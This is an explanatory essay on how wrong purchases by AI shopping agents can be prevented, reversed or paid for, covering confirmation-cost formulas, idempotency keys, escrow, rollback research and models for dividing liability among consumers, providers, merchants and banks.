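A wrong purchase can be stopped or repaired at four points. In case 1, the non-refundable room for $360, a spending limit below that price would prevent the booking. A confirmation screen would pause it until the guest had seen the price. If the hotel allowed it, the guest could cancel for free within a day. After that, only compensation is left, such as a refund or the cost of another room. Prevention is cheapest when it works, but spending limits and confirmation screens also block or delay purchases that the consumer wants.

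### Limits and single-use tokens

Goodwin advises agent providers to prevent wrong purchases by defining the type of purchase, the maximum amount, the permitted merchants and the timing. Users should also be able to narrow or withdraw their permission before the next payment. A list of permitted merchants stops a hijacked agent from spending the whole budget at an attacker's shop, but it also stops the agent from booking a better hotel that isn't on the list.

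A payment token that works only once protects against paying twice. For example, an agent might pay for a room, lose its connection before the confirmation arrives, and try to pay again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of fault on 12 business tasks, including a subscription renewal and a wire transfer. The agents completed 83.5% of their runs when nothing went wrong, but when the action went through and the confirmation got lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the runs they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply tried again repeated the action in 53% of trials. The main test used two small models, but newer commercial models showed the same gap.

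The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a code that the agent attaches to an order so that the seller's system can recognise a repeat. Keys raised the recovery rate from 40% to 100% for the subscription and from 65% to 100% for the wire transfer, but made no difference where the receiving system ignored them. A single-use token blocks a second charge even if the seller's system ignores keys, though the guest could still end up with two reservations, one of them unpaid.

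### When asking first is worth it

A confirmation is worth its cost if it saves more money than it takes in attention. Let *p* be the share of purchases that are wrong, *c* the share of errors that a confirmation catches, *L* the loss that the consumer can't recover, and *a* the cost of asking. On average, asking saves *p* × *c* × *L*, so it pays when:

*L* > *a* ÷ (*p* × *c*)

Asking the consumer to confirm a purchase is worthwhile when the unrecoverable loss from a wrong purchase would exceed $62.50 (1 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8)). This assumes that 2% of purchases are wrong, that confirmation catches 80% of those errors, and that each request takes $1 worth of the consumer's attention. The table shows how the threshold changes under other assumptions.

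| Wrong purchases | Errors caught | Cost of asking | Ask if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | $1 | $62.50 |
| 0.5% | 80% | $1 | $250 |
| 10% | 80% | $1 | $12.50 |
| 2% | 45% | $1 | $111 |
| 2% | 5% | $1 | $1,000 |
| 2% | 80% | $0.25 | $15.63 |

The loss in this formula is the money the consumer can't recover after a mistake, which may be less than the price. A $40 water filter that costs $6 to return puts only $6 at risk, so the agent should buy it without asking. A non-refundable room for $360 puts the full $360 at risk. A refundable room for $280 falls in between, because the guest has to notice the mistake before the cancellation deadline. If there is a 30% chance that they won't, the average loss from a mistake is $84, and the agent should ask before booking.

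Without published error rates, a provider would have to estimate *p*, and could vary the estimate by request. An agent that has found two Portlands and estimates a 30% chance of picking the wrong one should ask whenever more than about $4 is at stake (1 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8)). The user can also easily answer "Oregon or Maine?" correctly, but might miss the mistake in a long summary of the booking.

### Approving without reading

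The assumption that a confirmation catches 80% of errors may be optimistic. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each from an agent doing office tasks and procurement. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions. People approved 55% of those when they saw an ordinary short prompt, and 24% when they saw the original restriction, the exact action and its consequences. In the formula, these results correspond to catching 45% and 76% of errors. Most of the improvement came from the extra information, since a plain log of the agent's steps cut unsafe approvals to 32.5%.

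People took a median of 33 seconds per decision with the fuller screen, compared with 16 with the short prompt. At $20 an hour, 33 seconds is worth about 18 cents, so $1 is high for the reading alone, though being interrupted has a cost too. People using the fuller screen also refused 14% of legitimate requests, compared with 8% for the short prompt. The formula leaves out these wrongful refusals. If each one causes $5 of trouble, they add about 70 cents per request on average and raise the threshold for the fuller screen from $66 to $112.

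Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. About a third of them approved a $25 airport lounge pass, and a similar share approved $12 travel insurance. Some may have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it, not because they weren't paying attention.

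Another group in the same experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending and three other kinds of action. The share of the agent's overreach that they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that had to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. The EU's proposed settings for shopping agents would offer consumers a similar choice.

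Over time, people also stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. In a test, the company asked 1,053 paid professional testers of its coding agent to approve one clearly dangerous command per session. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

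Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing prompts with that automated check. Shoppers can also read a price more easily than programmers can read a command. But if confirmations caught only 5% of wrong purchases, asking for confirmation would be worthwhile only for losses above $1,000.

Fatigue also leads people to switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had approved all actions in advance, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, finds that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A provider therefore shouldn't treat ten quick approvals as permission to stop asking. The study also suggests that prompts show whether the user could recover from the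 action.

An agent booking a hotel should rarely ask the customer to confirm, and when it does, it should put the important facts first: "Portland, Maine. $360, which is $60 over your limit. No refund." Goodwin recommends a pause for unusual merchants, unusual amounts and new ways of paying, and a warning about unfavourable terms. The facts in the prompt should come from the hotel's order data, because an agent that has misread the cancellation terms will repeat the mistake in any prompt it writes.

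### Time to change one's mind

Card payments already have a pause between authorisation and capture. A hotel could wait a day before capturing payments for bookings made by AI agents, and release the hold if the guest found an error. Shopify points out that separating the two steps also suits merchants, who have a guarantee of payment and pay fees only on what they capture.

The hold reduces the consumer's available credit on a credit card, and on a debit card it ties up money in the bank account. It also lapses after some days or weeks, so it can't cover the months between a January booking and an August stay. And a delay doesn't by itself give the guest a right to cancel, so the hotel could wait a day, ignore the guest's objection and capture the $360.

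The guest therefore also needs a cancellation window. For bookings made at least a week before departure, US airlines have long had to let passengers cancel within 24 hours without a penalty or hold a fare for that long without payment. The EU and the UK give consumers 14 days to withdraw from a purchase, but this right excludes hotel rooms. Where no law applies, the window depends on the merchant's terms, and an agent can look for merchants that offer one.

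Even a one-hour cancellation window would help with errors that software can find. The provider could compare the order with the instruction and cancel a $360 room that exceeded a $300 limit. But a person has to notice that the room is in the wrong Portland, which may take longer, particularly if the agent booked it at 3 a.m. The window for such errors should start when the consumer receives the confirmation. In case 3, the false listing, a window helps only if the hotel honours it.

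Another option is to tell the agent to prefer refundable rooms, but these usually cost more. Suppose a non-refundable room costs $280 and a refundable one $310. If the agent gets 2% of bookings wrong, its mistakes lose an average of $5.60 per booking, far less than the $30 premium. Protection against the agent's mistakes would justify the premium only if it got more than 10.7% of bookings wrong (30 ÷ 280). A confirmation that costs $1 and catches 80% of errors is better value, because it saves $4.48 per booking on average. A traveller whose plans may change has other reasons to pay the premium.

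A provider could go further and forbid any action the agent can't undo. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a filter that searches for a way to reverse each action and refuses the action if no reversal scores well enough. They tested it with six models on simulated customer-service tasks. On airline tasks, four models scored higher with the filter, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest scored lower. On retail tasks, one strong model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented losses, so they don't show whether the refusals prevented enough losses to justify them. But they suggest that a blanket ban makes a good agent much less useful.

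### Escrow for payments that nobody can call back

Stablecoin payments through x402 are normally final. The alternative is escrow, in which a program on the blockchain holds the money until the seller fulfills the order. Fortune (2025) reported that Shopify and Coinbase had developed an escrow protocol to handle refunds and chargebacks. Like a card payment, the protocol has two steps. The buyer's money first goes into escrow, and the program then pays the seller or returns the money. If neither happens before a deadline, the buyer can reclaim the money without anyone's permission.

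A hotel limits how long it will hold an unpaid room. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) proposes rules for coordinating the hotel's deadlines with those for the escrowed payment. Suppose the guest can reclaim the money from 18:00, and the hotel may need ten minutes to collect it from escrow. The hotel must then confirm the room by 17:50 and keep it reserved until then. If it confirmed at 17:58, the guest might get both the room and the money. If it released the room at 17:00, the guest's money would stay in escrow for an hour with no room to pay for.

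Escrow protects the guest mainly against a hotel that never confirms. In case 1 the hotel confirms the $360 room, so it gets the money, and its rules determine the refund, which is nothing for a non-refundable room. A guest who spots the mistake earlier can't take the money back themselves before the deadline, because only the operator, the company running the service, can release it early.

The operator also decides when to pay the seller. If it pays before the hotel has confirmed, the guest must request a refund or challenge the payment within a set period. Mohammadkhani and colleagues work for XDC AI, which would be the first operator, and they haven't yet measured how the system performs. Escrow also costs money. In one existing service for hiring AI agents, the seller receives the payment minus platform and evaluator fees, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026).

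### How computers undo things

Long before AI agents existed, programmers handled half-finished work with database transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. To move $100 between two accounts, a database subtracts it from one and adds it to the other. If the power fails in between, the database restores the first account's balance (a rollback). Once both changes are complete, it makes them permanent (a commit).

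A transaction of this kind needs one system that controls all the data. A travel agent, human or artificial, deals with an airline, a hotel and a car rental company, and none of them will freeze its records while it waits for the others to confirm. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a looser arrangement called a saga. Each step takes effect immediately and has a second action that compensates for it if a later step fails.

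*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. Under a saga, the software cancels the hotel first and then the flight, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The traveller may still end up worse off than if the agent had booked nothing, because the hotel may charge a cancellation fee and the fare may have gone up by the time the traveller tries again.

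In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to language models early on. They argued that people often find it easier to judge a result than to check a plan, so an agent could act first and let the user review the outcome. This is safe only if the user can undo the action or the possible damage is small. GoEX therefore paired actions with ways to reverse them, such as deleting a Slack message after sending it. For databases, it could leave a change uncommitted until the user approved it.

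When an action couldn't be undone, GoEX limited the damage by restricting which accounts the agent could reach. For example, a request to send a message wouldn't unlock the user's bank account. Patil and colleagues suggested that a user might tolerate a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the model access to their bank account. Their paper describes a design and reports no test results. A spending cap on a shopping agent similarly limits the cost of a bad purchase, though it doesn't prevent one.

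### Agents that roll back their work

Newer systems for undoing agents' actions have produced results, mostly where one company controls everything the agent touches. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that repair faults in cloud computing services. If a repair makes things worse, the system undoes it and tries another. On two sets of test problems, its success rate was at least 1.5 times that of the best earlier agents.

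Perera and colleagues' system also works with outside services. It logs everything the agent does and looks up the matching cancellation for each step, so recovery doesn't depend on the model's memory. On complex problems, it was 1.5 to 8 or more times better, in both time and the amount of text processed, than systems in which a language model plans the recovery. But if it finds no matching cancellation, it treats the step as having no effects to undo. If the agent had booked a non-refundable room, the guest would still have to pay, even though the log would record a successful rollback.

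*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves irreversible steps until last. When it books a holiday, it reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately but holds the confirmation email until every reservation has succeeded. If the flight reservation fails, it cancels the others and discards the email. In simulated retail tasks with a 30% chance of a fault at each step, it completed 57% of tasks without leaving unwanted effects behind, compared with 0% to 7% for six alternatives. A simpler method that restarts from a saved point completed 53%, but with only 30 tasks per method, the difference between that and Atomix could be chance. In a separate test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should.

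*Cordon*, by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), also holds back outside effects, but releases none of them until it has checked the whole task. In a test, it stopped all 45 harmful tasks, while adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14. It could restore the agent's own files in about four milliseconds, but it could only compensate for a message or order that had already left the system, not undo it. Of the 435 works on AI agents in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 offer any form of rollback, and fewer still can undo a payment.

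A shopping agent could use the same ordering, reserving a hotel with free cancellation first and buying the non-refundable flight last. If the flight sold out, the agent could cancel the hotel at no cost. This protects against failed steps but not wrong choices. A mistaken booking in Maine that goes through without an error looks like a success, so nothing triggers the rollback until somebody notices.

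### What software can't take back

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person undoing the action must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it.

An edit to a file on the user's own computer can meet all three conditions. An email fails the third as soon as the recipient reads it, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. A non-refundable ticket fails the second because only the airline can return the money, and its terms allow it to refuse even if the agent sends a cancellation. A hotel booking can also fail the third, because the hotel may have turned away another guest. Software can speed up the cancellation request, but the hotel still has to agree to it.

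Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use and classed 21.5% as irreversible. Such ratings involve a lot of judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI system's help, he agreed with 75 and judged 67 of the tools harder to reverse than first rated. A provider that uses a list like this to decide when to ask the consumer for confirmation should expect errors in it, and treat a purchase from an unknown merchant as final until it has read the merchant's terms.

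### Who pays for easy cancellation

Free cancellation shifts the risk to the merchant, which has to keep a room or a product for someone who may not want it. Suppose agents reserve 20 of a hotel's 100 rooms for one night and cancel shortly before arrival, and the hotel resells 70% of those. Six rooms stay empty that night, and at $150 each the hotel loses $900. The hotel will try to recover that through higher prices, and guests who never cancel will pay part of it.

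Agents could make the problem worse, because they remove the effort that limits how many rooms a person reserves. An agent could book five hotels within a minute, keep watching prices, and cancel four of them on the last free day. This may serve one traveller well, but if many did it, hotels would fill up with bookings that were going to be cancelled. Hotels could respond with deposits, shorter cancellation windows or a limit on open reservations per customer. A one-hour window for correcting errors would be much harder to abuse than free cancellation until the day before arrival, and hotels rarely lose a sale by holding a room for an hour.

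The remaining drawback is inconvenience. Goodwin notes that making users review the terms before each purchase would reduce risk but also make the product less attractive. Suppose a consumer's agent makes 200 purchases a year, 30 of which could cause an unrecoverable loss of more than $62.50. If the attention needed for each confirmation is worth $1, confirming every purchase takes $200 worth of attention a year, while confirming only those 30 takes $30 worth. Confirming fewer purchases may also catch more errors, since people are more likely to read a prompt that appears only every couple of weeks.

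## Who should bear the loss

Even if agents improve and more purchases become reversible, some mistakes will cost money. If a guest cancels a wrongly booked room on the day of arrival and the hotel can't resell it, either the guest or the hotel loses the price of the room, unless a rule passes the loss to someone else. Under current US rules, the consumer will often pay in cases 1 and 2, and merchants bear most losses from online card fraud. The agent provider seldom pays. Lawmakers and card networks could divide these losses differently.

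### Five parties who could pay

The case for leaving the loss with the consumer is that they chose to use an agent, wrote the instruction and save time by using it. If they pay for mistakes, they have a reason to set limits and read confirmations, and people who never use agents don't have to subsidise those who do. But a consumer can't repair the software, or choose the most accurate agent when no provider publishes its error rate. Losing $360 also hurts most households more than it hurts a company with a million customers.

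The agent provider can do the most to prevent mistakes. It chooses the model, decides when the agent must ask the consumer, and can add a check that compares the price with the consumer's spending limit. Paying claims would also show it where its agent fails. But the refunds could be large compared with what it earns. With a 2% commission, a provider makes $5.60 on a $280 room, so refunding one $360 room would take the commission from about 64 such bookings. A small provider might be unable to pay, and a consumer who runs free software at home may have no provider to claim from.

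Merchants should pay for their own false listings. They can often undo other mistakes cheaply by reselling what the consumer returns. A hotel that refunds a $280 room and resells it for $250 loses $30, while anyone else who compensates the guest pays the full $280. But an innocent hotel never saw the limits the guest gave the agent and couldn't have prevented the mistake. If it had to pay anyway, it might block agents or raise its prices.

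Issuers already handle complaints and know how to recover money from other companies. The Consumer Bankers Association expects many consumers to turn to their bank when an agent goes wrong. But an issuer that sees only the merchant, amount and date can't tell whether an agent booked the wrong room. Issuers would probably pass the cost of refunds on to all their customers, including those who don't use agents.

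A shared fund could collect a small levy on every purchase made by an agent and pay consumers even if the provider went bankrupt. But with a flat levy, careful and careless providers would pay the same, so neither would save money by improving its agent.

The company that refunds the consumer doesn't have to bear the final loss. An issuer could refund the consumer first and then recover the money from the agent provider, as EU banks already do with licensed payment providers. The consumer would get a quick refund, and the agent provider would have a reason to prevent mistakes.

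### The cheapest way to avoid a mistake

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the US legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea that a loss should fall on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. The aim is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, so the party that pays may have done nothing wrong.

Suppose 2% of an agent's purchases are wrong and each wrong purchase costs $80 on average. The average loss across all purchases is then $1.60 (0.02 × $80). A check that costs the provider $0.50 per purchase can cut the error rate to 0.5% and the average loss to $0.40. That saves $1.20 per purchase, or $0.70 after paying for the check.

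The check costs the provider $0.50 and reduces losses by $1.20. If other people bear those losses, the provider has little reason to add the check. If the provider bears all of them, it will add the check. If it bears only a share, adding the check saves it money when that share is more than about 42% (0.50 ÷ 1.20).

Even if consumers bore the losses, the provider would have a reason to add the check if they could tell which agent was safer, because they would then pay up to $1.20 more per purchase for it. But someone who made 100 purchases a year would expect two errors a year from the worse agent and one every two years from the better one, and could easily put the difference down to luck.

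### Careless instructions and false claims

Consumers can also prevent some mistakes, but a full refund gives them less reason to try. Suppose careless instructions add half a percentage point to the error rate, with or without the provider's check. That costs another $0.40 per purchase, while writing a clear instruction takes $0.10 worth of attention. If consumers always get their money back, being careful saves them only the trouble of making a claim.

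A deductible, a fixed first part of each loss that the consumer pays, restores some of that incentive. The table compares it with other rules, assuming that every wrong purchase causes an $80 loss. The last column adds the remaining losses to the costs of the provider's check and the consumer's care, each counted only where the rule makes it worthwhile.

| Who bears the $80 | Provider's saving from the $0.50 check | Consumer's saving from $0.10 of care | Total cost per purchase |
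|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | $0 | $0.40 | $1.70 |
| Provider | $1.20 | $0 | $1.30 |
| Half each | $0.60 | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| Consumer pays the first $30, provider the rest | $0.75 | $0.15 | $1.00 |

Equal shares and the deductible both give each side enough reason to act, but equal shares do so less reliably. If the check cost $0.70, a provider that bore half the loss wouldn't add it, while one that bore everything above $30 still would. Under equal shares, a guest who lost $360 would also have to bear $180 of it.

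A deductible has its own drawbacks. The provider has no financial reason to prevent losses below $30, however many there are. The columnist whose agent bought $31.43 worth of eggs would have got back $1.43. It also seems unfair to make a guest bear the first $30 of a loss when the agent ignored a clear $300 limit. A better rule would waive the deductible when the agent broke a recorded limit and apply it when the instruction was ambiguous.

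The $30 deductible removes most of the profit from a small false claim but much less of the profit from a large one. Someone who lies about a $40 water filter gains $10, and someone who lies about a $360 room gains $330. Keeping a record of the customer's instruction and requiring the customer to return the goods would deter false claims more effectively.

### What followed the card liability caps

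Congress faced a similar problem when credit cards were new. In the late 1960s, US banks mailed millions of cards to people who hadn't asked for them. Thieves stole some from the post, and people risked getting bills for cards they had never received. In 1970 Congress banned unsolicited cards and limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. In 1974 it added the right to dispute billing errors.

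The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 extended limits on liability to debit cards and other electronic payments. Congress found that existing law left the rights and liabilities of consumers and banks "undefined". Rights and liabilities are also undefined for many agent purchases today.

Card payments grew enormously in the following decades, and the card networks voluntarily adopted zero-liability policies that went beyond the law. The Consumer Bankers Association says they did this because they thought consumers wouldn't otherwise have enough confidence in cards. Its head of policy, Kelvin Chen, credits clear rules with the mass adoption of electronic payments (quoted by Loyd in *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI, Consumer Payments, and the Future*). But cards also became more convenient and more shops accepted them, so the history doesn't prove that clear rules were responsible.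 Networks fund the protection through fees on merchants, which probably raise prices even for people who pay cash.

A comparison of US and British banks suggests that liability changes how companies behave. In a 2006 article in *Science*, Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore wrote that US banks had to refund disputed cash-machine withdrawals unless they could show that the customer was wrong, while British banks could usually blame the customer. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attributed this to bank staff becoming careless because they knew they could dismiss complaints. An agent provider whose terms make users responsible for every purchase might ignore complaints too.

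### Britain's refunds for scam victims

The UK's refund scheme for people tricked by fraudsters into sending a bank transfer is a recent test of shared liability. The victim approves the payment, so the ordinary right to a refund for unauthorised payments doesn't apply. Since October 2024, the victim's bank has normally had to refund the money within five business days, and the bank that received the payment bears half the cost.

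The bank can deduct up to £100 from the refund, and can refuse a refund if the customer wasn't careful enough, for example by ignoring warnings. It can do neither if the customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. The regulator originally set the maximum refund at £415,000 but reduced it to £85,000 after the industry objected, according to The Paypers.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the value of scams was about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower in the reimbursement scheme's first year than in 2023. The share of losses that banks refunded, including losses from scams outside the scheme, rose from 54% to 65%. The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year of new reimbursement* reported that banks returned about £173 million, or 88% of eligible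 losses, in the first year.

Fraud fell most at the firms where the financial incentive changed most. Before the scheme, a bank that received stolen money generally paid nothing towards refunds. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scam payments cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. The rules applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group and couldn't isolate the effect of the rules. But firms said in interviews that the rules had prompted or accelerated their work on prevention.

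The scheme didn't lead to many careless or false claims. Firms rejected about 4% of claims because the customer hadn't been careful enough and 0.2% as false, although some firms suspected more fraud than they could prove. However, only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the scheme, so it can't have made most people careless. Consumers would be more aware of a refund promise displayed in a shopping agent's app, and might rely on it more.

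The benefits may not have exceeded the costs. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and running the scheme, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics estimated another £18 million in benefits from scams that victims hadn't yet reported. But international scams, which the scheme doesn't cover, grew by £39 million a year. If the scheme caused all that growth, its net effect was between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the scheme was worthwhile, because scams would probably have increased without it.

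More recently, however, losses to these scams rose 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The figures come from the banking association UK Finance, which counts claims when banks close them and includes scams outside the scheme, so they don't directly contradict the evaluation.

The growth in international scams is a reason not to limit protection for agent purchases to one payment method. If providers were liable for mistakes on card payments but not on stablecoin payments, they could avoid liability by making their agents pay in stablecoins. Liability should therefore depend on the agent's mistake, regardless of how it paid.

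Britain's refund rules also leave out some of the companies best placed to prevent scams. About 69% of scams by number, and 30% by value, begin on online platforms, which don't contribute to the refunds. UK Finance and the Payment Systems Regulator want technology and telecoms companies to do more. If only issuers had to refund agents' mistakes, agent providers would likewise have little financial reason to prevent them.

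Firms also applied the rules very differently. One refused more than 25% of claims because the customer hadn't been careful enough, while others never used that exception. A rule that denied refunds to consumers who gave "unclear instructions" could produce similar differences between agent providers.

### Insurance for agents' errors

No insurer seems to sell consumers a separate policy against their agents' mistakes. The closest thing is a guarantee that American Express announced in April but doesn't yet appear to offer. "We're standing behind the agents," a speaker said in American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*.

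Companies can already insure against some failures of their AI. Munich Re has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover through the start-up Armilla for companies sued by customers over a faulty AI tool. This kind of insurance pays only if the company is liable, so a consumer whose claim fails under the provider's terms gets nothing.

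If providers were liable, insurance could protect consumers without removing providers' incentive to prevent mistakes. In the earlier example, covering all losses costs an insurer $1.60 per purchase without the check and $0.40 with it. A provider that added the check could save up to $1.20 per purchase on its premium. But insurers would need reliable error rates to set these prices, and might have to require providers to keep logs.

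At the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium, one participant suggested that states license AI providers and require surety bonds. If a provider doesn't pay consumers, the insurer that issued its bond pays them and can then recover the money from the provider. Others worried about the cost for start-ups. Getting money-transmission licences in 49 states can cost more than $1 million and take two years. A single federal bond for providers whose agents buy without confirmation would be less burdensome.

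### What the interested parties propose

Few of the organisations involved have proposed a rule on who should pay. The Consumer Bankers Association, which prefers private rules, reports that only a small minority at its symposium favoured legislation. But Loyd notes that it has also urged Congress to apply existing financial rules to companies that aren't banks. Doing so could move some costs from the association's members to AI companies.

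NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia warned in September that consumers didn't know whether they would be protected or whom to contact if something went wrong, according to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). The banks want AI agents to disclose their involvement in a purchase, explain more about how they make decisions and protect customers' data. None of the proposals Reuters lists would settle who bears a loss. The banks also objected to agents steering users towards payment methods with weaker protection, which could harm consumers and reduce the banks' card business.

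Consumer groups want clearer duties for AI companies. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists "Clarify AI contracting rules" among its seven main recommendations, but the list doesn't state who should pay. The US group Consumer Reports has worked with Stanford University on "loyal agents", which act in the user's interest. A duty of loyalty wouldn't necessarily help someone whose agent made a mistake while acting in their interest.

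Merchants can protect themselves without new rules by blocking agents, and large merchants can also use contracts to make the agent's provider pay. Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible for what the agent does, while Mastercard focuses on better evidence through *Verifiable Intent*. Both networks earn more when agents make more payments, and neither normally bears the price of a disputed purchase.

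OpenAI's terms make users responsible for their agents' transactions, which keeps the company's costs down. At a payments conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued instead that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported.

Legal scholars disagree about how much new liability is necessary. Desai and Riedl, who rely mainly on technical controls, accept that agents' speed could make their errors more frequent and costly than those of human agents. Their approach would reduce losses but doesn't settle who pays for those that remain. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom they cite, would hold the people and companies that design and use AI to objective standards of conduct. A claimant then wouldn't need to prove what the software intended.

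### Dividing the loss by cause

No single party can prevent every kind of mistake at the lowest cost, so the best rule depends on the cause. When an agent ignores a clear limit, as in case 1, the provider should bear the whole loss. In case 2, the consumer could pay a small deductible for leaving out the state, and the provider could pay the rest because it could have made the agent ask for it. In case 3, the hotel should bear the loss because its listing was false.

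When a thief logs in to the agent in case 4, the company whose identity check failed should bear the loss. This is often the provider or the issuer. If planted text hijacks the agent, the provider should normally pay, because it can test the agent against such attacks and limit what the agent can buy. If the merchant planted the text, the merchant should pay.

Finding out who was at fault can cost too much when the claim is small. Spending $40 to investigate an $80 loss would use up half the amount in dispute. For small claims, the issuer could refund the consumer at once, then charge the provider unless a saved record showed that someone else was at fault. Providers would then have a reason to keep good records, and consumers wouldn't have to wait for the companies to settle who should pay.
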